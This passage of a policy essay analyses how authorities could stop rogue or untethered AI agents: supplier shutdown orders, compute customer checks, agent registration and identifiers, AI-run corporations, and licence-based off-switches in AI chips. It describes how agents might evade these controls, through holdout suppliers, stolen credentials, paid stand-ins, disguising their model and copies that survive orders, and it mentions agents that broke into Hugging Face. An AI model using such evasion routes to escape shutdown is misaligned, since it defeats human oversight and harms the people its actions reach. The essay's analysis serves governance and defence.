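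The deployer controls an agent's interfaces and sometimes the server its program runs on, so when there is no operator, there may be no one to halt the agent at either point. If the model is open-weight, the model provider cannot halt it either, and a cloud company may control the servers for both the program and the model. Orders would therefore go mainly to infrastructure companies, but according to Perez, no AI law in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

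He proposes two changes. Whoever controls a site would have to maintain the ability to stop an agent there, and use it when ordered. In an emergency, the agency that oversees the system could also order infrastructure companies to interrupt specified activity by agents when this is necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Computing providers, gateways and companies that host models could all receive such an order. It would have to:

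- identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
- say what has to happen before service resumes, and who certifies that it has.

Anyone affected could ask for prompt review. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, have no time limit and can only follow an incident. Perez's version works much better when the operator can't be identified, because the agency could act before the harm and would need to find only the supplier.

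Perez wants an interruption plan in place before deployment that binds every company whose help would be needed to stop the agent. This part of his proposal works less well when no operator can be identified. The deployer would naturally draw up the plan and get the companies to agree to it, so an agent that nobody admits to running will not have such a plan. Suppliers could instead keep standing plans for any customer, but these could not list in advance the other companies a particular agent depends on.

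Containing the Conficker worm, a self-copying program with no known operator that spread from November 2008, took coordination among antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that manage internet domain names. They cooperated voluntarily, and one participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit." Perez found no law that obliges the companies behind a single agent to cooperate in stopping it. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign written agreements with the suppliers of its components, but these agreements cover the information and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

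A single agency with power over every site would still have to maintain contact with each company, put the steps in a sensible order and check that each had worked. If it closes the agent's cloud account and only later asks the bank to freeze the agent's money, the agent may have time to rent another machine.

### SB 1047's checks on computing customers

A cloud company can respond faster if it already knows something about the customer. Banks must establish who their clients are under "know your customer" rules, and an analysis for the California Assembly used the same name for the duties that SB 1047 would have placed on computing clusters. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a cluster as a set of machines that were linked by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations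 per second, and could be used for training AI.

When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the company operating the cluster would have needed procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information, and repeat the assessment before each use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing;
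- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the time of each access;
- promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models.

The company would also have kept records for seven years and shown them to the state's Attorney General on request.

The shutdown duty went further than the one on developers, because it applied to any model the customer controlled, whoever had made it. A cloud company would have had to be able to stop a stranger's copy of Llama. But the duty began only at the scale needed for training, and agents work at a far smaller scale. Until 2027, a newly trained model counted as covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The smallest cluster under the bill, running at its theoretical maximum, would have needed more than eleven days to reach that number:

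10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent running a 27-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per second therefore uses about 5.4 × 10¹² operations per second and would take more than half a million years to reach 10²⁶. A million copies on one customer's account would together take about seven months. The bill also had a lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, but no single agent would come near that either.

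The identity checks had gaps even for large customers. The express duty to validate the information applied only to repeated use. Cluster companies could also let a corporate customer submit company contact details instead of an individual's, so a shell company might have passed the checks. The civil penalty for a cluster company was capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later violations and $10 million in total for related ones. A company renting out $100 million worth of computing would not have worried about the lower figures, although the Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order.

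If a legislature lowered the threshold enough to catch small agents, it would impose identity checks on students and small businesses that rent a single processor, and the checks would still miss agents on privately owned hardware.

### Refusing service to unregistered agents

Under SB 1047, cloud companies would have served customers until they had a reason to stop. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by Cowen and Pearson, explores the opposite arrangement, in which suppliers refuse any agent that cannot show a registration. Cowen and Pearson call an agent untethered if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This includes an agent whose traceable owner is a shell company with no assets and nobody behind it to sue.

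Cowen and Pearson mainly ask whether agents would behave better if they had money to lose. An agent would register, deposit capital and receive a digital credential, which it would present when it bought computing or did business with anyone. If it caused harm, a court could take the capital. Nobody can compel an untethered agent to register, so the pressure has to come from the people and companies it deals with. Computing providers would demand the credential before renting out a machine, and anyone who did business with an unregistered agent might become liable for what it did. Cowen and Pearson also consider making agents buy insurance before they can buy computing, in which case insurers would have to estimate how dangerous each agent is.

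They borrow a comparison from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who likens an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. Such an agent would be "presumptively unlawful", and every compliant provider could refuse to serve it.

An arrangement like this would simplify shutdown orders, because the authorities could cancel an agent's registration and every compliant supplier would then refuse to serve the agent without a separate order. Tang and Saadé similarly recommend that authorisation be revocable and change with an agent's behaviour. The authorities could then also throttle an agent by narrowing what its credential permits.

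Cowen and Pearson call their essay an exploratory test, not a recommendation, and acknowledge its gaps. Requiring credentials for computing might work while a few large firms own most of it, but small and foreign providers weaken the check. Agents can also use stolen credentials or pay a person to open an account for them. In the AI Village, an experiment that gives agents a new goal each week, agents tried to complete a test meant to confirm that a user is human. Cowen and Pearson conclude that registration would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

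They also describe a paradox. An untethered agent needs capital before it can register, so unless someone lends it the money, it must first survive and earn that money outside the system. The scheme is supposed to prevent this but has to tolerate it for a while.

They answer that earning money outside the system is easier than spending it. An unregistered agent could not buy property or enforce a contract. Even if agents invented their own currency, they would have to exchange it for computing, hardware and energy, which people sell for ordinary money. This argument is persuasive for an agent with ambitious commercial plans, but an agent that only needs to rent one machine a month has to find just one seller who does not ask questions.

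### The comparison with Operation Choke Point

Governments have used suppliers this way before, sometimes badly. James Broughel, responding to the essay, recalls Operation Choke Point, a U.S. Justice Department programme begun in 2013 that pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate businesses. When a federal banking regulator later sent letters urging banks to hold off on serving cryptocurrency clients, critics in that industry called the episode "Operation Choke Point 2.0".

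Broughel does not think this history counts against Cowen and Pearson's approach. He argues that the officials chose the wrong targets, and that they worked through bank supervision because no statute would have let them act directly. He considers pressure on intermediaries legitimate if it targets conduct that nobody defends and rests on an open law, and he argues that it may be the only method available when there is no owner to fine or jail.

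An open law would fix the lack of authority, but suppliers might still turn away lawful customers. Suppose a hosting company earns $50 from a customer who has a one in 10,000 chance of being an unregistered agent that will cause $1 million of harm. If the company is liable for that harm, its expected cost is $100, so it has reason to refuse all such customers, even though 9,999 in 10,000 are innocent. These figures are invented, but the incentive exists whenever the possible liability is large compared with the fee. Perez's orders would weaken this incentive, because they name the activity to stop and do not penalise a company for serving the wrong customer.

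Broughel's main reservation is that agents could evade the rules, which affect an agent only to the extent that it depends on lawful businesses, as Cowen and Pearson had already conceded. He does not see this as a reason to reject the rules, since criminals also evade banking rules with false identities and shell companies, and nobody proposes abolishing banking rules for that reason. But he thinks that if fully untethered agents became common, the rules would mostly fail to reach them.

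He adds his own proposal, that computing and payment companies collect a small fee on every transaction by an agent. He compares it to a charge of a penny per email, which would cost an ordinary person little but would ruin a spammer, who would owe $100,000 for ten million messages. The fee would throttle agents without anyone having to identify the operator or decide which agents are harmful. It would do little about an agent that needs only a few transactions to cause serious harm, and it would also charge honest businesses whose agents make millions of small purchases.

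### How many suppliers have to comply

All of these schemes leave some suppliers that do not comply, and how much this matters depends on how many an agent can choose from. As an illustration, suppose that an agent can rent computing from any of n interchangeable suppliers, and that each obeys an order with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The agent has nowhere left to go only if every supplier obeys:

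P(no supplier left) = 0.95ⁿ

| Suppliers | Chance that none is left | Average number that refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |

Even a high compliance rate can therefore be too low when there are many suppliers. For a 90% chance that all 50 suppliers obey, the authorities would need each one to obey with a probability of about 99.8%.

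An agent needs several kinds of supply, which helps the authorities. If it can use 50 hosting companies but only ten payment companies, the authorities have an 8% chance of closing off hosting and a 60% chance of closing off payment. On the same assumptions, they have about a 63% chance of closing off at least one. Nearly all of that chance comes from payment, so it makes sense to begin with the supply that has the fewest sellers.

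The assumption that suppliers decide independently could be wrong in either direction. Many small hosting companies may resell capacity from the same large one, so a single order could stop them all. If all 50 suppliers always made the same choice, the chance that every one of them obeys would be 95% rather than 8%. But some suppliers may become more likely to refuse if they see the others obey, because the last seller can charge a desperate customer very high prices.

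Suppliers also differ in how reliably they obey. Suppose there are 20, of which 19 always obey and one, in an uncooperative country, never does. The average compliance rate is 95%, so the formula would give a 36% chance of stopping the agent, but the real chance is zero. Before relying on an average, the authorities would need to know which suppliers are likely to refuse.

The amount of computing the holdouts can supply also matters. Suppose the invoice agent was running 200 copies of itself, each sending ten false invoices a day, and the only two companies still willing to serve it have room for six copies between them. It now sends 60 invoices a day, down from 2,000. The authorities ordered a shutdown and got a 97% throttle, which is most of what they wanted for this type of fraud. If the agent is instead threatening to publish stolen medical records, one slow copy is enough to carry out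 the threat.

A surviving copy may also be able to spread again. Cowen and Pearson compare an unreliable kill switch to antibiotics, which leave behind the bacteria best able to resist them. If agents differ in how well they evade shutdown, the ones that survive repeated orders will be good at evading them. This prediction rests on an analogy and applies only to agents that can copy themselves.

Perez's emergency orders lapse unless the agency can show again that they are necessary. An agent that has shrunk to six copies may do so little harm that the agency struggles to justify a renewal. If the order then expires, the agent can return to all the suppliers that had obeyed the order.

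## Giving every system a responsible party

Suppliers can cut off an agent without knowing whose it is, but the person behind it remains unknown and can start again. Legislatures could try to prevent this by requiring every agent to have a named person or company that answers for it, and requiring suppliers to refuse any agent without one. Similarly, police can look up a car's owner after a crash because the law requires someone to register the car before driving it.

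The strongest argument for this approach is that operators would have to identify themselves, so the authorities would not have to find them. Operators now lose little by staying anonymous, but if an unregistered agent could not rent a machine or open an account, its operator would lose most of the benefit of running it. Most operators have nothing to hide and would register, leaving investigators with fewer agents to trace. Suppliers would also have a simpler task, because they could check whether an agent is registered without judging whether it is dangerous.

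Even honest people who use AI agents have a motive to stay hidden. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* that anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does, and so would rather that nobody could trace its actions. They add that copying an agent is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

### How an agent identifier would work

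The most detailed account of the machinery comes from Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They attach an identifier to an instance, meaning a model and its software as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Thousands of people may use the same model, so an identifier for the model alone would not separate the agent that sends false invoices from one that books holidays. For a single agent, the process would go roughly like this:

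1. A bank, platform or other trusted organisation authenticates the operator, which means checking that the operator is who they claim to be.
2. The organisation links that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues call these two steps identity binding.
3. Certifiers attach claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive information and how much it may do without human approval. The claims could come from the user, the deployer or an outside auditor.
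4. The agent presents its identifier to each business it deals with. The business verifies the claims and checks that they belong to this agent. This takes cryptography, because anyone could copy a plain number.
5. If the agent does harm, certifiers can revoke their claims, and businesses can refuse the identifier or restrict what its holder may do.

A trusted intermediary could keep the operator's name private and disclose it only when the law requires, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. A customer might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

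An identifier would do more than the credentials agents use now. A login token works for one service, so it cannot connect an agent's conduct on a job marketplace with its conduct at a bank. It also cannot connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates. If the invoice agent divided its work among 200 sub-agents, their identifiers could all lead back to it.

Chan and colleagues leave open who should make the claims about an agent, when to revoke them, and whether there should be a central registry. They expect digital platforms to be crucial to adoption because platforms have their own reasons to want identity checks. For example, one man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

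An agent can keep running after its claim is revoked, and other people will treat it differently only if they check its status. A business that checks before every transaction will learn of the revocation at once, but one that checks weekly may keep serving the agent for days. Issuers could limit this delay by making certificates expire quickly, say after 24 hours, so that an agent in good standing has to keep renewing. Ending access in the middle of a task is harder still. National Law Review lists it among the main technical questions for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency developing standards for agents.

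Operators could strip identifying information from an agent's output, and certifiers may do their job badly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one, presumably because a dubious website has more to gain from being certified.

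Many businesses could not require identifiers for all traffic, because they also serve people and ordinary software, which would not have any. An unregistered agent could pose as either. The separate channels for agents that Perez discusses would help, particularly if businesses slowed automated traffic in the channels for people. But even well-known companies may not label their agents properly. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent had broken the rules for how software identifies itself to a website.

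### The Algorithmic Corporation

An identifier helps the authorities find the operator, but the operator may have no money or may have been unable to foresee what the agent would do. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to act on agents as well as on people. They distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. Thick identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm.

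They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. It creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because an AI somewhere in this process connected the house to a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would show whose agent gave the approval, but it would not help much if that person had behaved sensibly and could not have known.

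One proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI would need the company's unique digital certificate to take any action in its name, such as signing a contract or spending money. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Because the owners must be identifiable humans, every certified action could be traced to a person, who would be responsible for any harm they could reasonably have prevented.

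Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the company's property. An AI needs money, energy and above all computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would own these. If an AI manager shared control with AIs that had other goals, those AIs might waste or steal its resources. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to choose and audit their subordinates carefully, and expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. The survivors would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would leave them less to spend on those goals.

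How well this works depends on how much the A-corp owns. Suppose it has assets A and could gain G from fraud, and a court would take everything if it caught the company. If the company cares only about money, the fraud is worthwhile when the probability p of being caught is low enough:

p < G / (G + A)

For an A-corp with $100,000 in assets and $30,000 to gain, fraud is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below about 23%. With only $10,000 in assets, that threshold rises to 75%. An A-corp can also keep its assets low by paying its profits to its owners, so a registry would need to set a minimum level of capital.

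The threat of losing property works less well for enforcing a shutdown order. An A-corp told to close down loses everything if it obeys, so the threat gives it no reason to comply, and it might spend or hide its assets first. A throttling order is easier to enforce with this threat because a company that accepts the limit keeps the rest of its business. The same applies to an order to remove one harmful AI from an A-corp that employs many, which would be like telling a firm to dismiss an employee.

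Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. He also worried that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require A-corp status for access to things agents cannot easily do without, such as American markets and computing.

### Dean Ball's case for admitting agents without owners

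Arbel and colleagues would require each agent to have a human owner. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks some agents will not have one, whatever the law requires. In a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he calls self-sovereign agents inevitable and asks how people should live alongside them.

Ball notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue but not self-sovereign. Their weights never left OpenAI's machines, so someone could have shut them down. He expects later agents to leave their developers' machines, for several reasons. Customers pay for most of the abilities that self-sovereignty requires, such as working for long periods without help. Protecting its money, computing power and copies of itself may help an agent achieve a long-term objective. Nobody can impose good alignment (training that makes a model's goals match what people want) on every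 AI company worldwide. He has also met people, some with considerable resources, who told him they intend to release self-sovereign agents.

He opposes a total ban. Running a large model costs money, so a self-sovereign agent has to earn an income. He argues that if the law shuts it out of legitimate work, it will turn to crime, just as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would instead give every agent a persistent identifier, like a Social Security number. An agent working for a person would have to be traceable to that person, and human users would need identifiers too. An agent with no human behind it could still register and go on trading as long as it behaved lawfully. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets.

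Some activities would remain off limits by default, such as buying houses or operating a bulldozer. Ball also considers attaching the identifier to a whole family of models, so that enough crimes by agents based on one model would blacklist every self-sovereign agent based on it. He hopes this would give AIs doing research at AI companies a reason to align their successors well. With open-weight models, an agent could escape a collective penalty by posing as a different model, unless someone could verify which weights it was using.

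The objection is that this concedes too much. One reader complained in a comment on the essay that people at AI companies keep calling the danger inevitable, as though they could stop only if somebody else made them.

The objection has merit, because Ball's argument establishes less than he needs. One determined person is enough to release a self-sovereign agent, so it is reasonable to expect that some will exist. But that gives little indication of how many there will be, and Ball himself is very unsure. He thinks there might be few if living independently isn't profitable. A ban could help make it unprofitable, and so reduce the number of these agents even if some are inevitable, just as laws against theft reduce theft without eliminating it.

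The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. An agent that loses its lawful income may turn to crime, or it may run out of money and stop. Legal work would also give agents money to copy themselves, and Ball identifies the cost of computing as the only intrinsic limit on their spread. He also expects competition to push pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence level, while crime can be much more lucrative, so access to such work might not do much to keep an agent from crime.

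Ball's argument is better for agents that are already loose. A ban gives them no reason to identify themselves, whereas a registered agent has a name, a record and some assets to freeze. The argument is much less convincing for agents that nobody has released yet, because a person still controls them and the law can punish that person for releasing them. Ball accepts that deliberate release may one day be a crime. A legislature could criminalize it now and still offer registration to agents that got loose by accident, though it would need a way to tell accidental releases from deliberate ones.

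None of this machinery exists, and Ball says that nobody is close to building it. He says an effort led by the American government would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He also insists that people should still be able to speak anonymously online, even if they cannot anonymously rent large amounts of computing. A system that identified every human user to trace their agents could easily put anonymous speech at risk.

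### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Congress has so far considered something much more modest. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September 2026. It would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. According to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how to:

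- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on the organisation's systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on a vendor's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft and for conduct outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any moment.

The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). They would be voluntary for most organisations. Gottheimer's office says federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios describes the rule for contractors more weakly, as a push to meet the standards when bidding for new work.

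The bill's voluntary standards would not oblige an anonymous operator to register anything, so Gottheimer exaggerates in saying that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. A hospital that followed the standards could find an unapproved agent and remove it from its network. That would be useful, but the agent could continue to run elsewhere. An intruder is also unlikely to present honest credentials, so the hospital would probably not know whose agent it was.

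The standards might matter more later, since a registration law would need an agreed way to verify agents. Infoblox, which sells domain-name services, supports the bill and praised it for promoting standards built on the internet's domain name system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, also supports it. Both companies would benefit commercially if agents identified themselves that way.

A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, comes closer to registration, with a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). The draft applies to online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers, and its main purpose, according to CyberScoop, is to let their users choose an outside agent. But a company that provides agents could lose access to a platform if it failed to register or repeatedly engaged in fraud.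 NIST would identify ways to verify an agent's identity and registration status (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Under Warner's draft, the company registers, so excluding it would cut off all its customers' agents, including the harmless ones. An agent that someone builds at home from an open-weight model has no such company. The platform could turn that agent away as unregistered, but only if it recognised it as an agent.

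### Anonymous launches, dead owners and powerless owners

Someone who launches an agent anonymously will not register it. A legislature can make failure to register an offence, but the authorities would still have to find the offender. Hu and Rong make the same point about identifiers, which work only if somebody is in a position to assign them. For such agents, a registration requirement would depend entirely on suppliers refusing service.

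The paid stand-ins and stolen credentials that Cowen and Pearson describe could also get an agent onto the registry. If a person with no savings signs the form for $500, the registry lists someone identifiable who cannot pay damages and has never seen the agent's code. If the agent uses a stolen identity instead, the registry lists an innocent person, and the authorities may lose time pursuing them. Checking documents would catch some stolen identities but not a willing stand-in. A large deposit would be a better safeguard, because somebody would have to risk their money.

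Even an honest registration can go out of date. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that principals may be dead or hard to locate. Their A-corp would normally survive its owner's death and pass to the heirs, who could then be contacted, whereas an ordinary registration would still name the dead person. If owners had to renew every 90 days, the registration would lapse within that time without anyone having to report the death. The lapse would stop the agent only if suppliers acted on it, and they would then also cut off the agent of an owner who spent three months in hospital.

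Finding a living owner may not be enough either. Hu and Rong call the A-corp a valuable answer to the accountability gap because it gives the authorities somebody to address. But they object that punishing the owners does not stop an agent that runs in sealed hardware on an open computing market and whose weights anyone can download. The owners could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control.

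This objection is correct about the running program, but a court would have more power over the company than the objection implies. A court that could cancel the A-corp's certificate could stop the AIs from making contracts in its name. It could also freeze any money the company kept in a bank. These measures would hurt an agent that depends on lawful trade, but would do little to one with its own wallet and a supplier that doesn't require a certificate.

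A registry could answer part of the objection by requiring owners to demonstrate, before it accepts an agent, that they can stop the agent and any copies it has made. Owners would repeat the test at each renewal in case they had since lost the keys. The registered owner would then be someone who could carry out a shutdown order. The rule would also exclude every self-sovereign agent that Ball wants to admit, since no human could pass the test on its behalf.

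## Building limits into chips and protocols

Developers, suppliers and registered owners can stop an agent only by acting after the danger appears. With a limit that takes effect by default, the system runs only while somebody keeps renewing its authorisation. If the owner has died, lost the keys or moved to a country that ignores the court, the authorities can let the authorisation lapse without the owner's help. This would work even on a sealed agent with its own wallet and no override, since the agent still needs a processor to run on.

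*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip when approval fails to arrive. The paper favors this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and kept it off the internet.

### How a chip checks its licence

The proposals concern AI accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the heavy calculation in AI data centres. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that a chipmaker could add by updating the firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts:

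1. The chip's owner applies to a regulator for a licence and gives the chip's device number.
2. The regulator writes a small file containing the device number, a licence number and an amount of work, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, so an owner cannot use one licence on two chips or twice on the same chip.
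4. The chip adds the permitted work to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. He estimated in 2024 that within a year the firmware could reach new chips and ones already sold. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 chip had the necessary security features. Someone with expensive equipment and physical access could still tamper with a chip.

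Petrie's 2025 design makes tampering much harder. It scatters thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data. Each circuit generates a random number and works only after it receives a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

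### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip whose licence has run out could continue at reduced capacity, or lose only one capability, such as fast transfers to and from memory, instead of stopping completely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) allows for either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown.

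The effect of throttling depends on which chip capability it limits. Slower links between chips would badly hamper a company training a large model on thousands of them, but would not affect an agent running on a single chip. Limiting memory speed would slow the agent, because a model reads its weights from memory as it produces each token.

Even then, the agent that sends false invoices could remain a nuisance. If the limit cut its output from 100 tokens a second to 10, and each invoice took 300 tokens, it could still write one every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. Stopping the chip would stop the invoices, at least until the chip received a new licence.

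### How quickly a 24-hour licence stops a chip

Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and the regulator decides, at a random moment, not to renew it. A chip that renewed a minute ago will run for almost another day, while one that was about to renew will stop almost immediately. The remaining time R is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 hours:

average R = 24 ÷ 2 = 12 hours

P(R > t) = 1 − t/24

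If 1,000 chips renew at times spread evenly through the day, about 500 will still be running 12 hours after renewals stop, 250 after 18 hours and none after 24.

This assumes that the licence expires after a set time, but Petrie's designs measure work. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about 5.8 days at two billion cycles a second. In the 2025 design the meter counts operations, so a chip working at a quarter of its full speed could make a day's allowance last four days. O'Gara and colleagues list elapsed time among the quantities a chip could measure instead. The chip would then need a clock its owner could not reset.

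Owners could also save up licences while the regulator is still issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed evidence that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The firmware version also has to record used licences in permanent memory, and existing chips may have room for only tens or hundreds. A chip with room for 100 would need each licence to last about 18 days to cover five years. Petrie suggests avoiding the record by having the chip send a new request, containing random data, each time it needs approval.

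| Licence arrangement | Longest delay after the regulator stops renewing | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours, none saved | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours, five saved | 144 hours | 132 hours |
| 18 days, none saved | 18 days | 9 days |

Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a brief failure of the licensing service would then stop innocent users too. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, so waiting for a licence to lapse is a slow way to respond to an emergency. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, so an order to a known company can work much faster.

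### Which licences to withhold

A licence can lapse without anyone obeying an order, but someone still has to decide not to renew it. A cloud company would probably renew the licences for thousands of chips automatically every day, including the chip running the invoice agent, so the agent could run for months on a properly licensed chip.

The regulator would have to find out which chip the agent was using, or withhold licences from all of the company's chips. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads. If the regulator used them to block a list of forbidden models, an operator could evade the list by altering the weights slightly. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but it would stop researchers and small businesses from running their own modified versions until somebody approved them.

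The mechanism works better on stolen or smuggled chips, because the regulator knows which device numbers to refuse. It could also expose anonymous operators who own their hardware, because an application could require the owner's identity, location and purpose. The operator would then have to give these details, lie about them or stop using the chip.

### When 70 percent of chips carry the mechanism

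Now suppose only 700 of 1,000 suitable chips have the mechanism. If the regulator withheld every licence, the other 300 chips would still be running after 24 hours. Total computing power would fall by 70%, assuming the chips were equally powerful, and every innocent user of the 700 licensed chips would lose service.

Withholding licences only from chips that run the agent would be fairer but might not stop it. If one copy of the agent is on a randomly chosen chip, there is a 70% chance that the chip has the mechanism. If there are ten copies, each on a different chip chosen at random, the chance that all ten chips have it is only about 3%:

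0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

These figures are based on a random choice of chip. An agent that can move will look for one of the 300 chips without the mechanism, and if it can rent one, the mechanism on the other 700 will not stop it.

Coverage might rise quickly once new chips had the mechanism. Petrie cites an estimate that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If this continued, no old chips left service and every new chip had the mechanism, the share of computing power it covered after t months would be:

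1 − 2^(−t/10)

On these assumptions, coverage would reach 70% after about 17 months and 95% after about 43, but the number of old chips without the mechanism would not change until they wore out. A company that needs 50,000 accelerators for a training run would find it harder and harder to get enough old ones, while an agent that needs one would have as many to choose from as before.

Regulators could reduce the stock of chips without the mechanism by getting owners to update their firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, or of keeping a warranty. These updates are more urgent because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers keep making chips without the mechanism, and new hardware designs can take years to reach production.

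Limits on every data-centre accelerator would still leave out ordinary computers. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Covering only these chips places little burden on other users, but it misses a desktop computer running a compressed open-weight model. Petrie's 2025 design has a similar gap because its stated aim is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. Someone could break the protection on one chip without defeating that aim, and one chip may be enough to run an agent.

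### Objections from Nvidia and security researchers

Nvidia rejects hardware off-switches outright. Its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in the post that off-switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

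The concern about hackers is reasonable, although Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends secure backups, and different keys for different batches of chips. The danger to medical scanners is a weaker objection to offline licensing, because a law could require it only for AI accelerators in data centres. A hospital that depends on a model running in one of those data centres would still be at risk.

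*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because manufacturers can gain performance and release chips sooner by neglecting security. Fixing a flaw found after release could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

Whoever controls the keys would also have considerable power over everyone else's computing. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three. A thief would then need two keys to forge a licence, but no single government could enforce a shutdown order, because the other two could keep signing licences. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery harder still, but it would let any one regulator halt every chip in the scheme, a power its government could abuse.

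### Current American policy

Congress is considering a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling of advanced chips to China. It would show where chips are but not switch them off, as Infobae explains in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). An analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, describes a draft that prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left throttling to a feasibility study.

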